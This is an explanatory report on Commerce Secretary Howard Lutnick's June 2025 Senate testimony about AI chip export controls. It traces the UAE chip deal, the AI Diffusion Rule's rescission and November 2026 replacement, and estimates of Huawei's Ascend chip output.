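# Howard Lutnick's June 2025 Senate testimony on AI chip export controls

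## What was the hearing, and how much of it concerned AI chips?

On 4 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee about the Commerce Department's budget for fiscal year 2026. The department runs the National Weather Service, the Census Bureau and the patent office, and it also decides which advanced computer chips may be exported. Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons of Delaware and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Lutnick about exports of AI chips, which are processors built to train or run large AI models. Their questions covered a Biden-era export rule that the department had just promised to withdraw and a deal to sell AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The two exchanges took up about seven minutes of a session of nearly two hours. By August the chairman of a House committee had cited them in a letter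 to Lutnick about chip sales to China.

The session opened at 10 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The Senate Appropriations Committee's web page for it, *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), lists Lutnick as the only witness. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, presided, and Van Hollen was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The subcommittee drafts the bill that funds Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. Six weeks later Moran reported that bill to the full Senate, at a total of about $82.6 billion, according to the committee's *Senate Report 119-44* (2025).

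That power over money is why a budget hearing can cover export policy. A secretary who wants funds has to answer senators' questions, and by custom they may ask about anything the department does. They get few chances to do so. The Census Project, a group that lobbies for the census, warned in its notice *Senate Appropriators to Discuss Commerce Department FY 2026 Budget* (2025) that this might be the year's only Senate discussion of Census Bureau funding.

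### The agency and the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export controls within the Commerce Department. It writes the rules, decides on applications for export licenses and pursues people who ship without one. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau's mission is to safeguard "the crown jewels of the American economy", by which he meant critical technology and supply chains.

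Large AI models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing capacity that AI chips supply, and American companies design the best of these chips. Export controls therefore give the US government some influence over who builds the strongest models. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote that the controls were meant to stop China's military from developing advanced AI and dominating the technologies that AI will drive (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

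According to FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, the first Trump administration cut China off from machines for making leading-edge chips, and the Biden administration then restricted the chips themselves. The letter lists ways around both controls, including smuggling, renting American chips remotely through the cloud, and Chinese production with equipment from allied countries whose own controls are weaker. Smuggling is a form of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or country for which BIS never licensed it. Because of the risk of diversion, a sale to a friendly Gulf state can worry people whose main concern is China.

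The commercial and diplomatic argument for selling chips abroad is that if American companies don't supply the world's data centers, somebody else may. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Kessler described a policy with two aims at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. The policy was meant to get American AI chips used worldwide, through deals like those in the Middle East, and to keep American technology out of the hands of companies such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. These aims are compatible only if the chips stay where the buyer promised to put them. Kessler said that each Gulf purchase would still need BIS's approval, and that the bureau would look at how secure the chips would be once installed.

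By the week of Lutnick's testimony, the government had decided not to enforce the January 2025 rule that set up worldwide, tiered licensing for AI chips, but had not formally repealed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release of 13 May, announced the end of the rule. Repeal takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, the official journal of regulations, and BIS said only that it planned to do this. In the meantime, Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying with it. BIS promised a replacement "in the future", but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out that the bureau had given neither a timeline nor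 any idea of the contents.

So the government would not enforce one rule and had not yet published another, but older limits on sales to China stayed in place. President Trump had also just announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Coons and Van Hollen had already opposed those deals by signing the letter in Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are The Art Of The Steal*, which urged Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to reconsider. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, another member of the subcommittee, had signed it too, but he asked about other subjects at the hearing.

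### Seven minutes out of 117

Most of the senators had come to discuss subjects other than AI chips. The only full text of the session is a commercial transcript, Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, whose timestamps run from 7:11, when Moran opens the hearing, to 2:03:42. The timestamps allow a rough estimate of the time spent on each subject. Some turns mixed several subjects, so the figures below could be off by a minute or two.

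| Subject | Minutes | Senators who raised it in questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, trade deals and bringing factories home | 27 | Collins, Moran, Kennedy, Shaheen, Murray, Britt, Graham |
| Weather forecasting and its staffing | 11 | Van Hollen, Reed, Murkowski, Peters, Moran |
| Broadband grants | 10 | Fischer, Moran, Murray, Peters |
| Fisheries | 9 | Collins, Murray, Murkowski |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 7 | Moran, Reed, Shaheen, Coons, Merkley |
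| AI chips and the UAE deal | 7 | Coons, Van Hollen |
| CHIPS Act grants | 3 | Merkley |

AI chips took up about 6 percent of the session, less time than lobster, salmon and Alaskan seafood. A little over half of the questioning was about tariffs, weather, broadband and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program that advises small manufacturers.

The budget explains much of this. In his opening remarks, Moran listed the administration's proposed cuts: 16.5 percent from the department, including $1.5 billion from the agency that houses the Weather Service, and an end to funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Senators defended programs with offices and beneficiaries in their own states. Moran was concerned about a forecasting office in Goodland, Kansas, that could not run around the clock, and Susan Collins about Maine's lobster fishermen. BIS has no such constituency,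 and the budget would have increased its funding.

Lutnick's prepared remarks did not mention AI chips either. The written version, the Department of Commerce's *Opening Statement* (2025), has one short passage on export controls. It credits new controls with protecting "cutting-edge technologies" and then gives the numbers of arrests, convictions and seizures. The statement mentions AI only in describing an experimental weather forecasting system.

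Coons turned to AI chips at about 1:21. They were one of four topics he had announced for his turn, and he spent roughly four minutes on them, between the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and patents. He first asked Lutnick how much AI would matter in this century, and Lutnick called it "the industrial revolution of our lifetime". Coons then asked how many advanced chips the United States and China would each make that year. Next he raised the withdrawn rule and the Emirates, and worried that America might come to depend on computing capacity in the Middle East. Lutnick replied to both points in a little over a minute. Coons ended the discussion "given the shortness of time" and asked no follow-up.

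Van Hollen returned to AI chips about an hour and 50 minutes in, during a second round that Moran fit in before an 11:45 vote. He had spent his first round on layoffs and weather offices. This time he spent three minutes on the Emirates' ties with China and on whether Congress would see the text of the agreement before BIS issued any licenses. Lutnick deferred to the State Department and offered to go over the deal with him privately. The discussion then moved to patents and Lutnick's public praise of Tesla stock.

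Two other moments came close to the subject. Patty Murray of Washington complained at 1:06 that Trump had blocked emergency funds the department counted on for export controls and other purposes, then asked about other matters. Jeff Merkley of Oregon questioned Lutnick about grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Those grants are separate from the export rules, which govern who may buy chips.

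News coverage, like the hearing itself, gave little attention to AI chips. Reuters' *Trump renegotiating Biden-era Chips Act grants, Lutnick says* led with the grants, which Merkley had raised, and mentioned AI computing capacity only in the last paragraph. Axios also led with the grants and noted that Lutnick had "briefly addressed" plans to replace the AI export rule. The Hill's *Watch live*, a notice for Lutnick's House appearance the next day, described the Senate session as a grilling over tariffs.

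### Things Lutnick did not say

The words "Huawei" and "Ascend" (Huawei's line of AI chips) do not appear in the transcript, and nobody gives a budget figure for BIS, though accounts of the testimony sometimes include all three.

The confusion about Huawei is the more consequential of the two. BIS had named Huawei's Ascend chips in its 13 May guidance on the risks of using them. On 4 June, when Coons and Lutnick discussed how many advanced chips China would make, Lutnick said around 200,000 without naming a manufacturer. According to Zafar, Bill Huizenga, who chaired the House hearing on BIS, asked Kessler eight days later whether that figure meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered with an assessment of Huawei's Ascend capacity alone, and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) correctly attributes that assessment to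 him.

Moolenaar's July letter also credited Kessler, but his next one did not. Writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) on 25 August, he told Lutnick that "as you noted in your recent testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee", the department expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips. The Senate transcript contains the number but does not name Huawei. The error is small and easy to make, since two officials from the same department gave the same figure eight days apart. But it confuses a forecast for the whole country with a forecast for one company, a difference Huizenga evidently thought worth asking about.

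The budget figures also come from outside the Senate hearing. The $303 million request for BIS comes from Kessler's appearance on 12 June, which Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) covered. The $122 million increase appears in an outline budget table that Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025) posted for Lutnick's House hearing on 5 June. Both figures describe the budget that the Senate subcommittee was reviewing, but nobody mentioned either one at its hearing.

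The June 2025 hearing could also be confused with another Senate budget hearing in April 2026, where Lutnick appeared and Van Hollen again asked about export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* reports on the April 2026 hearing.

### How far to trust the record

The sources for the hearing are the written statement, the video and the transcript. The written statement is official, but it covers only Lutnick's opening five minutes, and he did not read it out exactly. For instance, he described some of the goods in the enforcement figures differently. He discussed the export rule, the Emirates and Chinese output only in unscripted answers, which are in the video on the committee's site and in Rev's transcript.

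Rev's transcript is usable with some care. It labels John Kennedy, Reed and Jeanne Shaheen only as Speakers 1, 2 and 3, but Moran's introductions make clear who they are. It attributes nearly everything Gary Peters of Michigan said to Merkley. It also gets some words wrong, such as when Reed appears to speak of contracts stuck at the "Department of Congress", or when "Maine" is written as "main" in a reference to the state's lobster industry. None of the wrong speaker labels are in the AI chip passages, and the lines Axios quoted on the export rule match Rev's wording. Dailymotion has a captioned clip of Van Hollen's opening remarks, and its captions also closely match the transcript.

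Individual words in the transcript are less reliable. In Rev's transcript, Lutnick tells Coons that American chip production is "woefully inefficient" next to demand, but "insufficient" would make more sense. Either Lutnick misspoke or Rev misheard him, and only the video can show which. Moran offered Lutnick the last minute of the hearing to correct or expand on any answer, but Lutnick used it to thank the senators.

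Searches up to December 2026 found no printed official record of the Senate hearing. Such a record can include written answers to questions that senators send in after the hearing. Moran had invited further questions and asked Lutnick to reply within 30 days. If Coons or Van Hollen asked him in writing about the Emirates, his replies have not been found. The Government Publishing Office does list printed records for both June House hearings: Lutnick's, as House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2026* (2025), and Kessler's, as House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

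## What did Lutnick say would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and what did?

Lutnick told Coons that American allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies ran the data centers and the cloud services that used them. No such rule existed at the time, and none exists now. BIS did not publish a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026. Under the replacement, whether a sale needs a license depends mostly on which country the chips go to and who will use them, including remotely.

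### How the old rule worked

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license by default to export advanced AI chips to any country. How easily a buyer could get a license or an exemption depended on where it was based. The details below come from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in an archive of AI laws and policies.

The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, formed the top group. A company based and operating in one of these countries could buy chips without a license once it had certified that it would not pass them on. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS would normally refuse applications to sell to them. All other countries were in the middle group. BIS would normally approve sales to each of them until the country reached a cap, and refuse them after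 that.

The cap for each country was 790 million "total processing performance", or TPP, for 2025 through 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI models at the time, has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. A country whose government gave the US government the right assurances could get up to twice as many.

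Buyers could also get chips outside the cap. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no license. A bigger customer could apply to become a "validated end user", a status BIS granted after vetting the customer's security and ties to China. National status covered one country at a time, with a separate limit that rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by 2027. Universal status was open only to companies from the top group and let them build data centers almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power inside the top group and put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

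In January 2025, BIS (2025) called these controls necessary to protect national security. By May, under a new president, the bureau was calling the policies behind them "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that BIS also objected to "burdensome" requirements. Industry and foreign partners had been protesting, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

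### What Lutnick told Coons

Three weeks after that announcement, Coons complained that the administration had set the rule aside "without, to my knowledge, a clear replacement". He said the rule had required more than half of AI compute to be in America. He worried that without it, the United States could send the Emirates a large number of chips with no plan for building more at home. He also rejected an argument he had heard, that China would supply the Emirates if America didn't, and asked what Lutnick thought of it.

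Lutnick agreed that more than 50 percent of compute "must be on our shores" and said the Emirati deal required matching investment in America. He called the AI Diffusion Rule confusing and illogical, and said it was rushed through at the end of the Biden administration. As an example, he said Poland's prime minister had "hunted me down" to ask why a European country was in tier three.

Lutnick described a substitute only after that. According to Rev's transcript, he said allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data center operator" ran them and the cloud service connected to the data center was also American and approved. "So we control it while it's over there", he said. He did not get to the question about China supplying the Emirates.

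Lutnick gave only a thin outline of a policy. He didn't say which countries counted as allies, who would approve the operators, whether there would be any limit on numbers, or when BIS would write the rules. His plan was also more like the rule he was criticizing than he let on. Under that rule, universal status already allowed vetted companies to run data centers abroad under American conditions. Lutnick's version dropped the cap, or at least didn't mention one, and required the operator to be American, whereas a French or Japanese company could have qualified under the old rule.

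### Poland's tier and the 50 percent condition

Poland was indeed missing from the list of favored allies, but it was in the middle group, usually called tier two, and could have bought chips up to the cap. Tier three usually meant the embargoed countries, such as China and North Korea, which could expect a refusal. Lutnick was retelling a conversation, so the mistake may have been the prime minister's.

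The complaint was reasonable, whatever the number. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same basic cap as the United Arab Emirates, whose ties with China worried senators at the hearing.

Coons also misdescribed the 50 percent condition, and this error matters more because Lutnick accepted it. The condition applied only to American companies with universal status, and it required each to keep half of its own chips in America, not half of all AI compute. If the big American cloud companies had all signed up, it would have kept a lot of computing power in the country because they own so much of it, but it still would not have been a national quota.

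The two men agreed on a principle broader than anything in the regulation, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. Lutnick didn't say whose compute he was counting or what would happen if the American share fell below half.

### The Emirates as a test case

Lutnick's one concrete example was the deal with the Emirates. He said a buyer of a significant number of chips would be required to invest in America and build data centers there "for an equal amount of chips". Even if the Emirates kept this promise exactly, the chips would be split evenly between the two countries, so the deal alone couldn't produce the American majority that he and Coons wanted.

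When Van Hollen returned to the subject about 26 minutes later, the deal sounded looser. Van Hollen said the Emirates had recently held military exercises with China, called Falcon Shield, and had hailed a "golden era" in relations with Beijing. He wanted Congress to see the agreement, including side letters and security annexes, before any licensing, and Lutnick left that decision to the State Department.

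Van Hollen then quoted the Republican-led House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which in 2024 had insisted that Congress and the executive branch properly vet a much smaller deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. He asked whether that was good advice. Lutnick said he didn't know what the committee had been addressing, and that the current agreement was "not a legally-binding commitment" but "a framework on which to pursue things".

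That is hard to reconcile with "required", unless BIS planned to enforce the bargain through licensing, by withholding chips until the Emirati money arrived. Later reports suggest it did something like this. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects in the Emirates. BIS approved them after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in America, according to Business Recorder's summary of the story, *US approves some Nvidia UAE sales, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* adds that the timing of further permits would depend partly on how those plans went.

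Those first licenses went to American customers, including Oracle, which fits what Lutnick had told Coons. The next round is harder to reconcile with his testimony. In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 is Emirati, so its purchase meets Lutnick's condition only if an approved American company operates the chips.

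G42's allowance alone was larger than the old rule's basic cap for the whole country, because a GB300 scores more than twice as high as an H100. G42 could have applied for more under that rule as a national validated end user, but only if the two governments had first reached an arrangement.

Outsiders can't verify whether the Emirates have matched these chips in America. Lutnick spoke of an equal amount of chips. NDTV describes a match "on a dollar-for-dollar basis", which is different because a dollar invested in America need not buy chips. The Emirati ambassador's account is broader still, listing data centers alongside energy systems, chip factories, advanced manufacturing and critical minerals (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). If all of that counts, the Emirates could meet the dollar target while building much less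 computing power in America than they get at home.

### Seventeen months without a replacement

Coons had said there was no clear replacement, and that stayed true for nearly a year and a half. BIS was able to publish chip rules in this period. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued that January, allowed case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China. The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations at the time.

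In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Commerce Department press release that set aside the AI Diffusion Rule was legally a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has a chance to overturn it. If the press release counted as a rule, Commerce had skipped this step.

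Commerce argued that the press release only began a longer process and told the public how officials meant to use their discretion. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the repeal was still only a plan, so there was nothing final for Congress to review. (Commerce had published two versions of the press release, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one.) But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce was final, covered every company subject to the rule, and removed their obligations in practice. GAO also pointed out that Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal instruction would be unlikely to have. It concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

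The decision also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, a year after companies had heard it was finished. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that companies now had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

By then BIS had already tried once to replace the rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", and on 13 March it withdrew it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the government's regulatory agenda, the new rule was meant to rescind portions of the old one and create "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. That framework could have included Lutnick's American operators, but BIS never published the draft.

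The delay also left companies unsure whether an older license requirement was still in force. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, even in a country where other buyers needed none. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS told everyone to disregard the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, that it did, so chips for a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia, for example, had needed a license all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

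### The November 2026 rule

The replacement was an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and allows public comment afterwards. BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, released it in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a case.

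The new rule mainly targets the renting of computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in another country. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, compared with the 50,000 the old rule would have allowed a country like Poland.

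The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't easily stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

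The old rule also restricted renting. It barred validated end users from renting chips to any customer based outside the top group for training the most advanced AI models, so a Brazilian company would have faced the same restriction as a Chinese one. The new control applies to far fewer nationalities but many more uses.

The other main change is that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), this is because Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Singapore is home to Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Exporters don't need a license if the recipient or end user has its headquarters in the United States, but monthly reports are required.

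The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster identifies two provisions that remain. One lets manufacturers ship chips abroad for development, production and storage without a license, and the other extends American controls to chips made anywhere in the world with American technology.

Lutnick had told Coons that a majority of computing power "must" be in America. His department has kept some provisions but has now repealed the only one that resembled such a requirement, the condition that American companies keep half of their computing power at home.

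The outcome for Poland is better than what Lutnick described. Poland isn't in any of the groups of countries that need licenses, so a Polish company can generally buy chips without a license and without hiring an American operator. The company must not be Chinese-owned or rent too much computing power to Chinese customers. The Emirates still need licenses, as they have since 2023.

The exclusion for American companies in the five added countries comes closest to Lutnick's June 2025 formula, but it is narrower. A Malaysian company that bought chips and hired an American operator would have met Lutnick's condition. Under the new rule, it avoids the license requirement only if the American company counts as the recipient or end user.

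Lutnick had also assumed that having an American operator was enough to keep control of the chips. The remote-access rule applies equally to American operators, so an American company running a data center in Poland falls under it once it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

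## How many AI chips did Lutnick say China could make, and was the figure right?

Lutnick told Coons that China would probably make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Later estimates put Huawei's output alone at about 800,000, so his figure was probably too low by a factor of four. But many of those chips contained parts made in Taiwan and South Korea, and together they had only about a twentieth of the computing power of the chips Nvidia made that year.

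Coons first asked how many chips the United States would make. Lutnick answered in wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. He said America was making 200,000 and had demand for 10 million. A deal with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would raise production to 1.2 million, or about 12 percent of demand.

When Coons then asked about China, Lutnick replied, "They say they're making them and they are not", according to Rev's transcript. He added that the United States had restricted the tools needed for the highest-quality chips. Coons said the Financial Times had reported a figure below 400,000, and Lutnick answered, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000".

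Taken literally, Lutnick's two answers contradict each other. He may have meant that China couldn't match Nvidia's best chips but could make 200,000 weaker ones. Coons didn't ask whether he meant this, and summed up by saying that China was making 200,000 "of the most advanced chips" and the United States millions. But Lutnick seemed to have just said that China couldn't make the most advanced chips, and he hadn't given any number for American chips.

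### Huawei's Ascend chips

Three weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that their design or production had violated export controls, because such chips likely depend on American software or equipment. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know is connected with a violation, so a company using one of these chips risked fines, and its staff risked prison. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

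The department's press statement originally warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate export controls. The department later removed that phrase and referred instead to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. China's government had accused the administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva. The change softened the announcement more than the policy, since the guidance still threatened penalties for using the chips.

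On 12 June, Kessler applied the 200,000 figure to Huawei alone, as an upper limit, and said that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) quotes him warning against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly". Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called the figure "a surprisingly small number", Zafar reports.

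If Kessler was right about Huawei, that company alone would account for nearly all of Lutnick's figure for China, even though Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips.

### Converting chips to wafers

The number 200,000 came up twice in Coons's exchange with Lutnick, once for American wafers and once for Chinese chips. These are not equal amounts, because a wafer holds many chips.

The piece of silicon cut from a wafer is called a die. A finished AI chip contains one or more dies packaged together with memory. For a wafer of diameter *d* and dies of area *S*, a standard approximation is:

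dies per wafer ≈ π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies lost around the edge. For a standard 300 mm wafer and a die of 800 square mm, which is close to the largest that manufacturers can make, the formula gives 88 − 24, or about 65 dies per wafer. If each chip had one such die and none were defective, 200,000 chips would need about 3,100 wafers.

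The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square mm each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that in May 2025 an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated the yield, the share of dies that work, at around 30 percent.

| Assumptions | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer | Wafers for 200,000 chips |
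|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die per chip, no defects | 65 | 65 | 3,100 |
| Two 665 mm² dies per chip, no defects | 80 | 40 | 5,000 |
| Two 665 mm² dies per chip, 30 percent yield | 24 | 12 | 17,000 |

Even at the low yield, making 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would take only a twelfth as many wafers as Lutnick said America was making. If all those American wafers had carried AI chips of the larger size, they would have held about 13 million dies, including defective ones. But Lutnick didn't say which chips the wafers carried, so this doesn't confirm Coons's "millions" either.

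The calculation also casts doubt on the Chinese figure. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, SMIC could process 17,000 wafers in less than two weeks. It used most of this capacity for other products, such as phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make. Still, it could have made enough dies for far more than 200,000 Ascends if it had given them priority.

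### Later estimates of Huawei's output

The Mizuho analyst had predicted 700,000 Ascend chips for 2025 more than two weeks before Lutnick testified. In September, Patel and colleagues put the year's total at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". In 2026, Epoch AI estimated 800,000. The last two estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI takes some of its data on memory production from SemiAnalysis, and Huawei has not published a count that could confirm any of these figures.

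Other estimates were lower, but still higher than Lutnick's. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, not counting older models. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 as a middle estimate and 800,000 as an aggressive one in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which argued that Huawei could not catch Nvidia at either level.

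McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which would support the official figure. But the September analysis gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, for 2026, and counts only the 910Cs that Huawei could make with Chinese memory.

Forecasts for 2026 have also varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall below the 2025 level unless Huawei got more foreign memory. Epoch AI now estimates about 1.5 million chips for the year, half of them the new Ascend 950PR, which gets around the shortage by using a slower type of memory. Huawei also gave the 950 series smaller dies, probably to improve yields.

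### Chips made in China and chips made from foreign parts

There is one reading on which Lutnick's answers look better. He may have been thinking only of chips that China could make for itself.

Patel and colleagues found that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained in violation of export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips would have needed at most about 2.5 million dies, so Huawei could in principle have built all of them without any dies made in China. When the analysis firm TechInsights took apart the Ascend 910C, it found a processor from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

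An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as much as it needs a processor. HBM stacks memory dies so that data can move quickly. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month after the US announced new HBM controls in December 2024, before companies had to comply.

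Analysts disagree about how many Ascend dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which was more than Huawei had memory for. McGuire thought it possible that SMIC had made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. So "they are not" could be either close to the truth or badly wrong about Chinese-made dies.

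Neither Lutnick nor Kessler made this distinction, though. Kessler projected deliveries to customers, which include all finished chips, wherever their parts came from. The 200,000 figure was too low a forecast of finished chips by every estimate above.

It makes less difference to a comparison of computing power. Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 percent by computing power. For 2025, McGuire put Huawei's computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei made 800,000 chips. Coons was right that the United States was far ahead, if chips made in Taiwan for American companies count as American.

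Production figures also leave out the foreign chips China has. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

### How the numbers entered the debate over Nvidia's sales

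David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told the senators that in April 2025 the administration had blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. The administration reversed that decision in July. According to Patel and colleagues, Lutnick said sales had to resume to restart Chinese shipments of materials American industry depended on, so his stated reason was trade rather than Huawei's output.

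Huawei's output mattered more in the next decision. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States, MeriTalk reported. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. According to a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quoted, the decision took account of estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Officials had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system.

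Moolenaar challenged both points in a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. He wrote that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips to get its result, and that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale without foreign parts. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, all using foreign memory, supports his second point.

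Administration officials seem to have given too low a figure in June 2025, which made export controls look very effective. Six months later, the administration reportedly relied on a figure that seems to have been too high and made the controls look futile.

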